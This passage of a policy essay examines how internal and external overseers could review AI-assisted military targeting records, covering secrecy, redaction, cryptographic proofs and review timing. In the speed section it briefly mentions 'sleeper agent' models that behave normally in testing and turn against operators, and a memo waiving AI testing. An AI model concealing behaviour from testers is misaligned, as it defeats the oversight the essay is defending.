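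The Government Accountability Office (GAO) must usually request records and wait for agencies to provide them, which the law requires within a reasonable time. If an agency does not, the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, can send a written request to the agency's head, who then has 20 days to respond. GAO can eventually sue, but not over records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence.

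GAO carried out 741 audits and other reviews of the Pentagon between October 2021 and August 2024 and named only five with significant delays, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of DoD Processes and Procedures for Addressing Information Requests* (2025). The inspector general examined three of the five, including a review of the Pentagon's law-of-war policies. In those three cases, GAO waited 10 to 23 months for highly sensitive information, such as classified documents and plans for future operations, and never used the formal request with the 20-day limit.

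GAO had picked out the three cases as problems, so they are not typical, but they involved the kind of material that an audit of targeting would need. If GAO had opened such an audit on the day the Iran war began and waited ten months for the first sensitive files, it would have received them at the end of December 2026.

Direct access avoids this wait, but inspectors can see only what the systems retain. In June 2026, CTIVD completed an investigation of how the Dutch services handle bulk datasets, which are large collections of data mostly about people the services are not investigating. CTIVD's *Toezichtrapport over verwerking van bulkdatasets door de AIVD en MIVD* (2026) reports that departments used different procedures, some collections did not appear as bulk datasets, some employees could open restricted data without authorization, and the logs of who had seen which data were inadequate.

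### Technical staff

Direct access is also of little use to reviewers who cannot interpret what they find. For example, rerunning the warehouse request without the August image requires someone who can operate the model and judge whether a change in the score is more than random variation.

Overseers have known for years that they lack technical staff. In 2019, Michael Atkinson, then inspector general of the US intelligence community, warned that agencies were investing heavily in AI but not in overseeing it, which could lead to an "accountability deficit", as Strout reported for C4ISRNET. At the 2023 meeting of the five countries' watchdogs, Atkinson's successor, Thomas Monheim, said that inspectors general could not rely on departmental briefings about new technology and needed their own expertise. A survey of the members found that recruiting technical staff was a common difficulty.

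Some review bodies are trying to close the gap in expertise. GAO plans to monitor the government's use of AI and hire AI experts (Will, 2026, *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years*). CTIVD can hire outside experts when it considers this necessary. This is a sensible way to get rare skills for a single investigation, but the best-qualified experts on a targeting system may have worked for the company that built it.

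Even good technical staff may learn little about a contractor's product. According to Bot Mutiny, the Air Force told GAO that its industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. An outside reviewer would probably face the same problem.

### What the AI reviews have examined

External reviews of AI have started with broad questions. In an October 2025 letter to ministers, including the defense minister, NSIRA said it would study how departments define, use and govern AI in national security and intelligence, to provide a baseline for later reviews. It copied the letter to the head of the armed forces. NSIRA's findings do not appear to be public yet.

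CTIVD's exploratory review covers AI and automated data analysis at the civilian and military intelligence services. It is meant to show in general how the services use these tools and to estimate the risks, especially to citizens' rights. The committee will then decide whether to investigate the lawfulness of particular uses.

GAO has published more, but its report is about management. GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one use of AI each, including automatic target recognition. According to Bot Mutiny, nine of the ten had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or taken steps to do so, and seven had taken steps to establish oversight activities. GAO cautions that the answers do not represent the whole department. The answers also do not show how often target-recognition software was wrong or whether its users noticed.

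These are reasonable places to start, but an inventory cannot show whether officers catch bad recommendations. NSIRA's *Review of the Communications Security Establishment's Targeting Activities* (2026), which opened in January 2026, may provide a closer test. The Communications Security Establishment is Canada's signals intelligence agency, so "targeting" most likely means choosing whose communications to collect rather than whom to strike. The two decisions are still similar in form if software suggests a person and an analyst accepts or rejects the suggestion.

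In its report on bulk datasets, CTIVD warned that AI could make such data both more useful and more intrusive. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2026) says that the services appear to be training their own AI on the data.

The committee asked the services to study automated "data lineage", which traces where a piece of data came from, how the agency processed it and where it ended up. This would help with recommendation records too. In the warehouse case, it would show which other targets had relied on images from the same August flight. In their formal reply, *Aanbieding beleidsreactie CTIVD rapport nr. 84 over verwerking van bulkdatasets* (2026), Dutch ministers agreed to the study but said they would have to weigh the value of such tracing against the storage it required.

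### Whether anyone has to act

Most of these overseers can only make recommendations. Dutch ministers accepted most of the recommendations on bulk datasets in whole or in part but rejected one, which asked for rules on when to assess the combined privacy effects of several datasets. They replied that existing rules require a separate assessment of each dataset, and that the proposal would probably put even harmless collections under heavy restrictions. The lack of such rules could matter for AI, because software that recommends a target may combine sources that reveal little individually.

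A temporary law gives CTIVD binding powers over a few matters, such as how long the services may keep using certain bulk datasets. The British commissioner's office has a stronger power, because many surveillance warrants cannot take effect until its judges approve the minister's decision to issue them. Neither this power nor CTIVD's extends to airstrikes.

In Canada, NSIRA sends its classified report to the responsible ministers and later publishes a summary, to which departments can attach a response. A department that rejects a finding may then have to defend its reasons in public. In the United States, the Pentagon had 1,567 open GAO recommendations in July 2026, including 53 marked as priorities, according to Legis1. Some were recent and others take years to carry out, but the number shows that the department is under little obligation to act quickly.

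Officials can also ignore internal overseers. The DoD Inspector General recommended that the under secretary for policy, whose office approves the release of operation plans, write clearer steps for handling GAO's sensitive requests. The under secretary had not replied when the audit came out.

A good argument against making findings binding is that a reviewer who could veto targets would become part of the command and share responsibility for the strikes they allowed, much as a military lawyer does. Requiring the ministry to answer each finding by a fixed date, with reasons, would put pressure on it without giving the reviewer a role in operations.

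### Closeness and independence

At the 2023 meeting, Craig Forcese, NSIRA's vice-chair, opened a discussion of the difference between oversight and review. Oversight bodies are inside the chain of command and take part in approvals, while review bodies are outside it and can only make recommendations. Overseers can stop a mistake before it happens, but taking part in the decision gives them a stake in it.

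Working closely with a system mainly helps inspectors understand it and notice problems early. A tester who uses targeting software every week may notice that officers never open the small warning icon, months before that habit leads to a death. An outside reviewer might learn of it only from the file on a bad strike. Insiders also know which database is unreliable, or which form field the clerks fill in without checking, facts that seldom appear in a manual.

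External bodies depend on what a service's own compliance staff know more than their formal powers suggest. Before and during CTIVD's investigation of bulk datasets, the Dutch services themselves reported several breaches of the rules to the committee. The committee had access to the systems and might have found the breaches anyway, but the services' compliance staff saved it a lot of searching.

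External bodies can also work more closely with the services they oversee. CTIVD has put increasing effort into early discussions with the services so that it can raise legal risks before they lead to violations. This gives it some of the advantages of an insider. But a reviewer that has informally accepted a new targeting tool may later hesitate to criticize it, so the reviewer should record what it said in those discussions.

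Independence matters most when the findings would embarrass the people in charge. Hegseth could shrink the testing office with a memo, but he had no such power over GAO, whose auditors do not work for him. A year later, GAO published an account of the damage for Congress. Its warning came after much of the expertise had gone, and it could not restore the positions.

Internal overseers are usually more useful before a system enters service and during a campaign, because only someone nearby can act in time. External overseers are more credible after a disputed death, or when the complaint is about the minister's own policy. A country that has only internal overseers will struggle to investigate its leadership, and one that relies only on external overseers will often learn of a fault too late.

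### The case for giving both the same record

An agency with both an internal and an external overseer may give the internal one the original file and the external one a summary. If the two then disagree about a strike, nobody can tell whether the difference in what they saw caused the disagreement. Giving both the same record removes this doubt and lets the external body check the internal one's work.

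Suppose the inspector general examines 200 approved recommendations and finds serious faults in four. An external body then draws 20 at random from the 196 that passed and finds serious faults in three. If that rate held for all 196, the inspector general would have missed about 29. Twenty files are too few for a precise estimate, but three faulty ones would justify examining more. If the external body had seen only the inspector general's report, it would have seen a fault rate of 2 percent and probably not investigated further.

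Sharing also gives the internal overseer some protection. A secretary gains less by blocking an inspector general's inquiry if an external body can open the same file, and an inspector general under pressure to soften a finding can point out that somebody else will read the evidence. US experience offers modest support for this, since internal and external overseers have each brought weaknesses in the other's position to Congress's attention. GAO described what had happened to the Pentagon's testing office, and the Pentagon's inspector general documented how long GAO had waited for records.

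A file would also be harder to alter unnoticed if both bodies regularly collected the latest hash of a tamper-evident log. A later change would then conflict with two outside copies of the hash instead of one. An agency that showed the two bodies different versions would have to explain why at least one version did not match.

The two overseers could still ask different questions. CTIVD judges whether the services acted lawfully and leaves their effectiveness to others, while a testing office mainly checks whether software works. In the warehouse case, a tester would ask why the warning was only a small icon, and a legal reviewer would ask whether the officer took enough care before approving. Both would need to know what the screen showed during those 50 seconds.

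Having an external body as well as an internal overseer would mean that more people know the secrets, although the external body can read the file in the agency's own system without keeping a copy. Two reviews of the same strike also take up more of the officers' time, and each overseer may assume that the other has checked the difficult part. Dividing the work clearly would help with both problems. The internal overseer could review widely and early, while the external body rechecked a sample and took over any inquiry that a minister had blocked.

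Most countries would have to change their laws to adopt that last rule. In the United States, if the defense secretary stopped the inspector general from examining a set of recommendation records, an external overseer with the necessary clearances would automatically get access to them. The secretary could still keep investigators away from a raid before it happened, but could no longer end scrutiny of it afterward.

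The internal overseer should probably not share its drafts and interview notes with outside bodies. Testers and lawyers may stop writing down tentative doubts if they expect outsiders to read them, and officers may talk less freely to an inspector whose notes go to another body. The recommendation record is different because the system creates most of it automatically at the time of the decision, before anyone knows who will review it.

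## Secrecy: what could be lost by sharing the records, and how to limit it

Sharing recommendation records with outsiders could cause six different harms, which governments often present as a single objection. Each additional reader is one more person who might leak a record, and a leak could expose a current plan, an intelligence source or a contractor's trade secrets, or teach an enemy how to deceive the software. Sharing a record could also break a promise to a foreign partner, and officers might write less frankly if they expected outsiders to read it. Tighter security would not prevent these last two harms, because they can occur without a leak.

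### Plans, sources and the software's weak points

A leaked plan is most dangerous before the operation. If the plan for the warehouse strike had leaked at 22:00, four hours beforehand, air defenses could have been waiting for the aircraft. By morning the plan was no use to the enemy, so this harm justifies delaying access to the record but not refusing it permanently. But the record of a finished strike can still contain a current plan. The fuel depot that the software ranked second might be the next night's target. The agency could redact that entry until officers had struck the depot or dropped it as a target, as long as it told the overseer that it had redacted something.

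Sources remain vulnerable much longer, and an informant who reported on the warehouse might be in danger for decades. But a reviewer mostly needs to know how old the report was, how reliable the informant had been and whether the other evidence was independent, and can learn all of this without the informant's name. Intelligence agencies already divide their most sensitive material into compartments, each open only to people cleared for it. Most reviewers could read a file that called the informant "source 14", and one specially cleared inspector could read the full version if the case depended on the informant's identity.

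An enemy who knew how the software scores buildings could send empty trucks to a decoy to raise its score, or hide a real depot by lowering its score. This knowledge stays useful for as long as the army uses the software, so delaying release by a few months would not help. The risk is a good reason not to publish cutoff scores or unrepaired weaknesses, such as Maven's early trouble with tanks in snow, but a poor reason to hide them from a cleared inspector, who might get the weaknesses fixed.

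### Reading rooms and access logs

The US Congress already controls who reads classified information and where. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026), each House member may have at most two personal aides with security clearances. Neither may have access to "sensitive compartmented information", the category that protects many intelligence sources and methods. A member who wanted help with a target file based on intercepted calls would therefore need a committee aide.

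The House intelligence committee can give a member from outside the committee a full file, part of it or only a briefing. It also decides whether the member may bring cleared staff or take notes. These limits reduce the risk of a leak but make the file less useful. A member who reads 30 records alone and without notes will probably not notice that recommendations the software scores at 87 percent are right only 60 percent of the time. Letting the member bring a cleared statistician would add one reader and make the visit far more productive.

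A reading room at the agency keeps copies from leaving the building, but overseers then have to work on the agency's computers. In 2014, the CIA's inspector general found that agency employees had improperly accessed Senate investigators' files on a network the CIA had set up for their study of its interrogation program. An agency that can see which files an inspector opens may also learn what the inspector suspects.

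Logging overseers' access to the records helps trace leaks and discourages overseers from opening records they don't need. The Senate intelligence committee's security director already keeps a written record of which material goes to senators outside the committee. For recommendation records, the overseer's security office should hold the log and open it to leak investigators when there is a specific suspicion. The agency would then have evidence after a breach but could not follow an inquiry day by day.

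### Do overseers leak more than agencies?

The evidence is old and incomplete, but it does not suggest that legislators are the main source of leaks. *Sharing Secrets With Lawmakers*, a CIA monograph (Snider, 1997), reported that intelligence agencies gave Congress high marks for protecting their information. Apart from a few well-known and dated cases, no agency employee interviewed could point to a leak by members or their staff. There were close calls, including one in which a member told an analyst that the public needed to know what she had just heard and that she was declassifying it, and staff had to restrain her.

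This track record is only partly reassuring for target files. Snider also found that Congress did not routinely see raw intelligence (unevaluated reports, usually from a single source), and a recommendation record could contain a lot of it.

The executive branch has often been accused of leaking. In 1986, the chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, David Durenberger, accused the Reagan administration of more unauthorized disclosures than any before it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Administration Security Leaks Criticized*. A committee report later that year called administration disclosures and leaks "so commonplace as to imperil many sensitive programs and operations", the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported. In 2017, Republican Senate staff counted 62 leaks related to national security in President Trump's first 126 days, compared with eight in the same period under President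 Obama. The news stories containing the leaks cited current and former officials, including intelligence officials, according to Next TV's *GOP Report Recommends Investigating Leaked Stories*.

The people who made these counts and accusations had political reasons to blame someone else, and investigators seldom establish who leaked. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the FBI opened and closed 85 investigations of leaks to the media between September 2001 and February 2008, and none led to a prosecution. The law professor David Pozen argues that this is only partly because leakers are hard to catch, and that the executive branch in practice condones much of the leaking it condemns.

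An accusation is not proof either. Representative Robert Torricelli nearly lost his seat on the House intelligence committee in 1995 over information about CIA operations in Guatemala, but the House ethics committee eventually cleared him, according to Fox News' *Congressional Leaks*. The revelations prompted a CIA investigation, which found serious wrongdoing by the agency.

Nobody appears to have measured leaks per person with access, which would be the fair comparison. The executive branch has far more people with clearances, so it should produce more leaks even if its employees are just as careful. Sharing a file also adds more risk when few people can already open it. Fifteen committee members would more than double the readership of a file open to ten people, but would make little difference to one open to 5,000. A single inspector is therefore a better choice than a committee for files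 that few people can open.

### Trade secrets and frank remarks

A contractor may fear that a competitor will learn how its model works. The concern is mainly about certain readers, such as an outside expert who might later work for the competitor, and a conflict-of-interest rule can exclude them. Contractors may also overstate how much of the record it covers. The prompt, the images, the ranking and the approval belong to the ministry's side of the transaction, and the state-owned software layer that Wei and Shu propose could log them without the model's code. If an inspector needed to test the model, the contractor could rerun the warehouse request without the August image while the inspector watched. The ministry can write these terms into the contract before it buys the software.

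The loss of candor is harder to prevent, because officers become less frank once they expect someone to read their remarks, even someone trustworthy. An analyst who thinks a commander is rushing may not write that down if a legislator might quote it on television. Written remarks like this make up a small part of the record. The inspector could read the originals, while the committee received a summary that gave the author's role instead of a name. Officers would need to know that this protection ends if the inspector suspects a crime.

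### Promises to foreign partners

Some of the evidence in a target file may come from foreign intelligence services. They share it under the "third party rule", also called originator control, which forbids the recipient to pass it on without the supplier's consent or to use it for a different purpose. *Surveillance by intelligence services* (2017), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, describes the rule as central to trust between services. It adds that services use the rule to keep overseers away from anything involving international cooperation.

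According to the agency's report, the rule is also meant to stop a piece of intelligence from seeming to be confirmed when it has only passed through several services. Suppose two allies both reported ammunition in the warehouse, but relied on the same informant. Software that counted their reports as independent would give the building too high a score. An inspector who could not see the reports' sources would miss the error, so withholding partner material can hide a fault that the rule is supposed to prevent.

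Germany's constitutional court has considered the rule for two kinds of overseer. The first was a parliamentary inquiry that wanted the lists of "selectors", or search criteria, that the US National Security Agency had supplied to Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND. The United States had not consented to their release. The Federal Constitutional Court (2016) held that the inquiry's right to evidence covered the lists in principle, but that the government could withhold them because a breach of confidence might seriously damage intelligence cooperation.

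The government had told the inquiry how the services compiled and filtered the selectors, and how many the BND had rejected. The court considered the names on the lists less important for overseeing the government. That reasoning would be weaker for a target file, because an overseer judging whether a particular warehouse was a lawful target would rely mainly on details about the building and learn little from the number of rejected targets.

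The second case concerned the BND's surveillance of foreigners abroad. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 19 May 2020* (2020) required the legislature to ensure that the BND could not use the third party rule to block independent legal oversight. The overseers must be strictly bound to secrecy and separate from parliament and its political channels. The judges pointed out that the rule is a practice based on agreements between services, which governments can change. Germany must keep its existing promises but arrange future cooperation so that these overseers no longer count as third parties.

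Together, the rulings treat partner secrecy as a reason to limit what parliament sees, but not to shut out an independent inspector. This division is sensible, and other European countries have moved the same way. The EU agency's report found that some member states increasingly did not consider oversight bodies third parties. According to *Gesetzentwurf der Bundesregierung* (Rath, 2026), the German government proposed in August 2026 to strengthen its Independent Control Council, which would exercise court-like oversight of both the BND and the domestic intelligence service. The council's remit would presumably still not cover an army's targeting software.

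If a partner still refuses consent, its own overseer may be able to read the missing part. In 2015, oversight bodies from Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland began a joint project in which each investigated its own country's handling of foreign terrorist fighters. A similar arrangement could let one country's inspector check a satellite image while another country's inspector examined the strike that relied on it. The inspectors would need permission to tell each other at least whether the image was out of date.

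### One record, three views

Since most of the harms depend on the reader, the moment or the level of detail, an agency can keep one record and show different parts of it to different people. For the warehouse strike, the views might look like this:

| Part of the record | Inspector | Legislative committee | Public, once the fault is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Coordinates and all 40 scored buildings | A warehouse, ranked first of 40 | A warehouse, with the district and date |
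| Evidence | Both images, with their dates and origin | One image three days old, one about nine months old | Some of the intelligence was out of date |
| Software | Model 4.2, the prompt, the settings and the 87 percent score | The system's name, its error rate and how many other strikes relied on old images | Software recommended the target |
| Warning | An image of the screen and the viewing log | The officer never opened the warning | The officer missed a warning about old intelligence |
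| Civilian harm | The full calculation | One death expected, four people killed | One death expected, four people killed |
| Approval | The officer's name and the time, 21:40 | The officer's rank and authority | An authorized officer approved the strike |

The public column includes the place and date because everyone nearby already knows where the bomb fell. The committee gets one figure that is not in the warehouse file, the number of other strikes that relied on old images. The inspector would have to work it out from other records, and it would be more useful than the building's coordinates to legislators deciding whether to change the rules.

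Small disclosures can add up. If the public versions of 50 strikes each named the district and the type of evidence, an enemy might work out where the army relied on satellites and where it had informants. The agency could avoid this by publishing the types of evidence only as annual totals.

The agency should not write the committee and public versions alone, because it could leave out whatever embarrassed it. The inspector could certify that both versions were accurate and that each deletion was made for security reasons. The German court required something similar in 2020. It held that independent overseers must be able to take their criticism to parliament, and thus to the public, in an abstract form that protects secrets.

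Publishing redacted records has worked for some surveillance programs. Patel notes that Congress required the government to review important opinions of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for declassification. The published opinions, often with passages blacked out, showed the public how some programs operated and whether agencies had followed the rules. Target files contain more operational detail than a court's legal reasoning, so a larger share of them would probably have to stay secret.

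### Proving a fact without showing the record

A committee that receives only the middle column has to trust that it matches the original. A cryptographic commitment can replace some of that trust. It works like a sealed envelope that the agency hands over on the day of the decision:

1. The software takes one entry, such as the 87 percent score, and adds a long random number.
2. It calculates a hash of the two together, as a tamper-evident log does for its entries, and sends the committee only the hash.
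3. If the agency later reveals the score and the random number, the committee recalculates the hash. A match shows that the score has not changed.

Without the random number, the committee could calculate the hash of every score from 0 to 100 and see which one matched. If the software commits to each entry separately, the agency can open the approval time and leave the informant's report sealed.

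A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about a sealed entry is true without opening the entry. A simple game shows how this is possible. An analyst claims that two satellite photographs differ, but the inspector can't see a difference and the analyst won't say where it is. The inspector hides the photographs, secretly swaps them or leaves them in place, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. They repeat this 20 times. If the photographs were identical, the analyst could only guess, and the chance of guessing right every time is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the inspector can be confident that the photographs differ, but still doesn't know how.

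Computers can do something similar with numbers. Suppose a rule bans strikes based on images more than 180 days old, and the agency has committed to the date of every image. The agency and the committee agree on a short program that compares those dates with the approval date. The agency's computer runs the program on the secret dates and produces a proof, which the committee's computer checks against the commitments. The committee learns that every image was recent enough, but not when any of them was taken. In the warehouse case, the agency could not have produced a valid proof, because the August image was too old.

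The same method could prove that an authorized officer's digital signature was on the final version of a plan, that the software ran a required check, or that the estimate of civilian deaths was below a set limit. Foreign partners might also allow a proof about an image that they would not let a committee see.

A proof, like a tamper-evident log, cannot show that entries are false or missing. If a clerk had entered the wrong year for the August image, the warehouse could have passed the date check.

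No proof can show that a judgment was reasonable. Someone has to read the file and weigh the circumstances to decide whether 50 seconds was long enough, or whether the officer should have asked for a newer image. These techniques are therefore most useful for people who cannot have the record, and they are a poor substitute for letting an inspector read it.

Proving that a large AI model calculated its answer correctly generally takes far more computing power than running the model, so it is better to start with proofs about dates, signatures and counts. A committee could also uncover a secret by asking too many questions. If it asked whether an image was less than 180 days old, then 170, then 160, it would soon know roughly when the image was taken.

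### Deeks's secrecy surrogates

Government agencies share secrets with some outsiders whose help they need, even though those outsiders have no formal right to oversee the government. In *Secrecy Surrogates*, Deeks (2020) argues that these outsiders can act as surrogates for a public that cannot see the secrets, and press the executive branch on its behalf. The traditional surrogates are Congress, the courts, and leakers and whistleblowers. Deeks adds technology companies, state and local governments, and foreign allies. These three groups have leverage because they can withhold cooperation, and they can object in private without revealing anything.

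Deeks developed the idea for cyber operations, election security and counterterrorism. For military targeting, allies and companies matter most, since a city government has little to do with a strike abroad. An ally can refuse to share intelligence or to let aircraft use its territory. It also has reason to ask questions, because its own courts or parliament may later examine its part in a strike, and it may be partly responsible under international law. For example, before letting a bomber take off from its territory, it could ask how old the images of the target were.

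But an ally may lack the means to spot a mistake, or may keep quiet about it for fear of losing access to US intelligence. It may even welcome the mistake. Deeks gives the example of an ally that leaves faulty intelligence uncorrected because it expects the United States to detain someone the ally's government dislikes.

Companies have conflicts of interest too, since a supplier that criticizes a ministry may lose its next contract. Patel doubts that technology companies will restrain security agencies, given how strongly AI companies promote their products for national security. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is partial evidence against this. According to Wei and Shu, Anthropic defended limits on how its models could be used, especially for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon responded by treating the company as a supply-chain risk. So a supplier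 will sometimes resist, but the government can penalize it for doing so. Because the dispute was about which uses to allow, it is weak evidence of whether a company would report a bad target recommendation.

Wei and Shu want armed forces to be able to replace any supplier's model without disrupting their work. This would protect the state's control over its decisions, but it would also weaken the supplier as a surrogate, a role that Deeks argues depends on the government needing the company.

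Deeks also acknowledges that surrogates intervene unpredictably, that the executive chooses what to show them, and that most see only a small part of what it does. Secrets could also leak from each surrogate, although in 2020 Deeks knew of no high-profile leaks from them. In a talk described by Carnegie Mellon University, Deeks said that no surrogate was perfect or provided comprehensive oversight.

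Suppliers may be most useful as a source of leads for overseers with stronger powers, and Deeks suggests that Congress draw on what they have seen. For example, a supplier might notice that officers had suddenly begun to reject far more of its software's recommendations. If its contract allowed, it could tell a cleared committee which week's records to request, without handing over any records itself.

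## Speed: when review can happen and how much can be reviewed

An overseer entitled to see recommendation records may still get them too late to matter, or get more than anyone can read. Independent review can happen at several points: a reviewer can approve the system before anyone uses it, approve a single operation, receive notice while operations continue, or examine the records afterward.

| Moment of review | What it can prevent | Delay it causes |
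|---|---|---|
| Approval of the system before use | A fault that would recur in many recommendations | Weeks or months before the first use, then none |
| Approval of a single operation | That particular strike | Minutes to hours for each target |
| Notice while operations continue | Further strikes with the same fault | None, unless the overseer can order a halt |
| Examination afterward | The same mistake in later operations | None, apart from officers' time for interviews |

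Approval before use can achieve a lot with little work, because one repair improves every later recommendation. In the warehouse example, it might have led to a fix for the small warning icon, but testers could not have known that an aid organization would rent the building. Tests can also miss deliberate sabotage. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe "sleeper agents", models that someone has tampered with so that they behave normally in testing and work against their operators once a certain condition arises.

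An approval also goes out of date when the software changes. In a January memorandum, the Pentagon (Department of War, 2026) told its AI office to arrange for the latest models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release. The memorandum listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, and set up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not found in a statute. If a test took two months, the forces might replace the model before the results came in. Testers could run each new version on a fixed set of past cases with known answers, which might take hours, and keep the long tests for major changes. Congress would have to require these tests by law to stop the board from waiving them.

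Approval of individual operations is the only outside check that could have saved the four workers in the warehouse. This check need not have delayed the strike. The officer approved the strike at 21:40 and the bomb fell at 02:00, so a reviewer could have spent half an hour on the file and finished with almost four hours left.

Notice comes too late to affect the first strike, and its value depends on the pace of the campaign. At the Iran war's average of 425 targets a day, notice after 48 hours would come about 850 targets later, and notice after 72 hours about 1,275 targets later. A later review is slower still, but the reviewer knows the outcome and can compare many cases.

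### How many reviewers a campaign would need

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. While a reviewer spent half an hour on one file, about 21 more would arrive.

The average pace is more manageable. At 425 targets a day and 30 minutes each, full review takes 212.5 hours of work a day, or about 27 people working eight-hour days. Giving everyone two days off a week raises the staff needed to about 38. The estimate depends heavily on the half hour allowed for each target, which is long enough to check the dates of the images and what the officer saw, but not to reanalyze the original intelligence. If each file took a full working day, 425 reviewers would need to be on duty. These figures cover only targets that forces struck, and reviewing rejected recommendations would add to the work.

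A team that is large enough for an average day can still fall behind. Twenty-seven reviewers can read 432 files a day, so a first day with 1,000 targets would leave 568 unread. If the remaining 16,000 of the campaign's 17,000 targets arrived evenly over the next 39 days, the team would need almost four weeks to clear the backlog. That delay would be tolerable if files were reviewed after the strikes, but if strikes needed prior approval, hundreds of them would have to wait.

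Even 38 reviewers would be a small expense for a military with more than 100,000 Maven users. Finding enough people with the right skills and clearances would be harder. Britain shows that independent approval can work at this volume for simpler decisions. Staff at IPCO, the office that supports the UK's surveillance commissioner, handled about 298,000 authorizations for communications data in 2024, or roughly 814 a day, according to the *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). Communications data show who contacted whom and when, but not what they said.

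IPCO aims to process the most urgent requests within six working hours, less urgent ones by the end of the next working day, and routine ones by the end of the sixth working day. Judging a target is much harder than deciding whether the police may see a phone record, and six hours would be far too long if the target were moving. IPCO's experience suggests that an oversight body should expect its workload to grow faster than its budget. Applications for communications data rose by 31.5 percent between 2020 and 2024, while IPCO's funding for 2025–26 fell by about 4 percent.

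### The commander's objection

Suppose an enemy rocket launcher stops for ten minutes, fires and drives away. If an outside reviewer takes 30 minutes to approve a strike on it, the launcher escapes and its rockets may kill soldiers or civilians. Commanders can reasonably object that delay can also lead to deaths. These deaths are easy to undercount because it is hard to prove that a strike would have prevented them.

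The Pentagon's leaders apply this argument to AI policy as a whole. The Department of War memorandum states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Defense Secretary Hegseth said in a speech that the department now treats barriers in testing as "operational risks" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). That may be true of some tests, but the memorandum does not estimate the risks of moving too slowly or of imperfect alignment.

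Review after the event adds little delay, because the software records the decision automatically and nobody waits for the reviewer before acting. If reviewers examined 150 files from a campaign and interviewed the approving officer for an hour in one case out of ten, the interviews would take 15 hours of officers' time. Officers who expect questions may hesitate more, which would add some delay, but much less than stopping every strike for approval.

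Review after a bad strike cannot help the people it killed, so prior approval is worth having where time allows. The commander's objection is weakest for fixed targets such as buildings. The intelligence on the Minab school had been out of date for years, and an independent reviewer could have checked it at any point without delaying an operation. A fixed site can become an urgent target, for example if an enemy commander visits it for an hour, but reviewers could still have checked in advance what the building was.

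Careful review inside the chain of command may slow a campaign more than outside review does. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of the targeting process. If that took 30 minutes per target, it would need the same 27 people, and strikes would have to wait for their review. A commander who rejects this as too slow is objecting to internal review as well as outside review.

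### Urgent warrants in British surveillance law

British surveillance law has a compromise for urgent cases. Normally, a minister or senior officer decides to issue a warrant for the most intrusive methods, such as intercepting someone's calls, and a judge must approve the decision before the warrant takes effect. IPCO's *Useful Definitions* calls this the "double-lock". The judge sees the same application as the minister and reviews whether the surveillance is necessary and proportionate.

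In an urgent case, the agency can act on a warrant before a judge approves it. Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the judge must then approve or refuse the warrant by the end of the third working day after it was issued. If the judge refuses, the warrant ends, the agency must stop as soon as it reasonably can, and the judge may order it to destroy what it collected. Even if the judge does not refuse, an urgent interception warrant expires after five working days unless the minister renews it with a judge's approval.

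The government's *Interception of communications code of practice* defines urgency by whether the agency could reasonably get a judge's approval in the time available. An urgent case should involve an imminent threat of death or serious harm, or a brief opportunity to gather intelligence. One of its examples is a suspected arms dealer who booked a two-day visit to Britain at short notice and will arrive within 24 hours.

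In 2024, 264 of the 3,058 interception warrants IPCO counted were urgent, or about 9 percent. For equipment interference, which includes hacking phones and computers, the figure was 565 of 3,028, or about 19 percent. The Interception of Communications Commissioner (2016), a predecessor of the current commissioner, reported only about 80 urgent cases among 3,059 interception warrants. The rise is weak evidence of abuse, because the older system required only the minister's approval, and adding a judge means there is more often too little time for every step.

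The communications-data system offers clearer evidence that agencies overuse a fast track. Requests in its most pressing category still need approval first, but they go to the front of the queue. Their share more than doubled between 2019 and April 2024, when it reached 25 percent, and IPCO found that some public authorities were misusing the category, which delayed routine requests. After IPCO raised the problem with them, the share fell to 18 percent by November. An urgent procedure for military targets would need similar monitoring, with regular counts of how often each headquarters used it.

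Judges seldom refuse applications. In 2024 they refused 13 across all types, including one for interception and eight for equipment interference. They also asked for clarification in 93 cases, and could approve most of them once the applicant supplied more information or revised the request. The refusals alone understate the judges' influence, but judges who deferred too much would also refuse few applications.

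Governments can extend review deadlines under pressure. IPCO's *Coronavirus Act 2020* describes how the government temporarily gave judges nine working days instead of three to review urgent warrants during the 2020 coronavirus outbreak. There was a good reason for that extension, but a ministry could justify a similar one equally well during a war.

The Dutch government wants to make later review the normal procedure for some targets. A draft law published in August would let the intelligence services pursue people working for designated foreign adversaries without prior permission, according to DutchNews (2026). A watchdog would check afterward and could halt operations. Defense minister Dilan Yesilgöz said that by the time the services get approval, hackers "have already gone". The services had also blamed the oversight system for slowing them down before an earlier temporary law, as about:intel's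 *The Dutch Temporary Cyber Act* notes. The country's watchdogs object that the new powers would mean much less oversight, DutchNews (2026) reported in September. The draft law would replace prior approval for a whole class of cases, which goes well beyond the British exception for when there is no time to ask.

### Whether the compromise fits lethal force

The British procedure works partly because a judge can undo some of the harm. Destroying a recording does not fully restore the person's privacy, but it stops the agency from using what it heard. Nobody can reverse a strike, so a judge's refusal three days later would not help the people killed.

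The procedure suits permission to keep using a system better than it suits a single strike. A headquarters that urgently needed new targeting software could start using it at once, and an independent reviewer would then have to confirm or withdraw the permission. After the warehouse strike, the reviewer might suspend recommendations that relied on images more than 180 days old and allow the rest. Permission should lapse if nobody confirms it, so the ministry has a reason to send the files promptly.

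A limit of three working days would be too long. If a headquarters switched on a system on a Friday, the reviewers would have until the end of Wednesday. By then, a campaign at the Iran war's average pace would have struck about 2,125 more targets. A 12-hour limit would reduce this to about 210, but the reviewers would need a night shift.

British law also has "thematic" warrants, which can cover a group of people involved in one investigation. Under many of these warrants, officials can add a person and tell a judge soon afterward. Similarly, a reviewer could approve a category such as artillery depots in one district and receive notice of each building officers added. The category would have to be narrow, since a broad one such as "sites supporting the enemy" could include almost anything.

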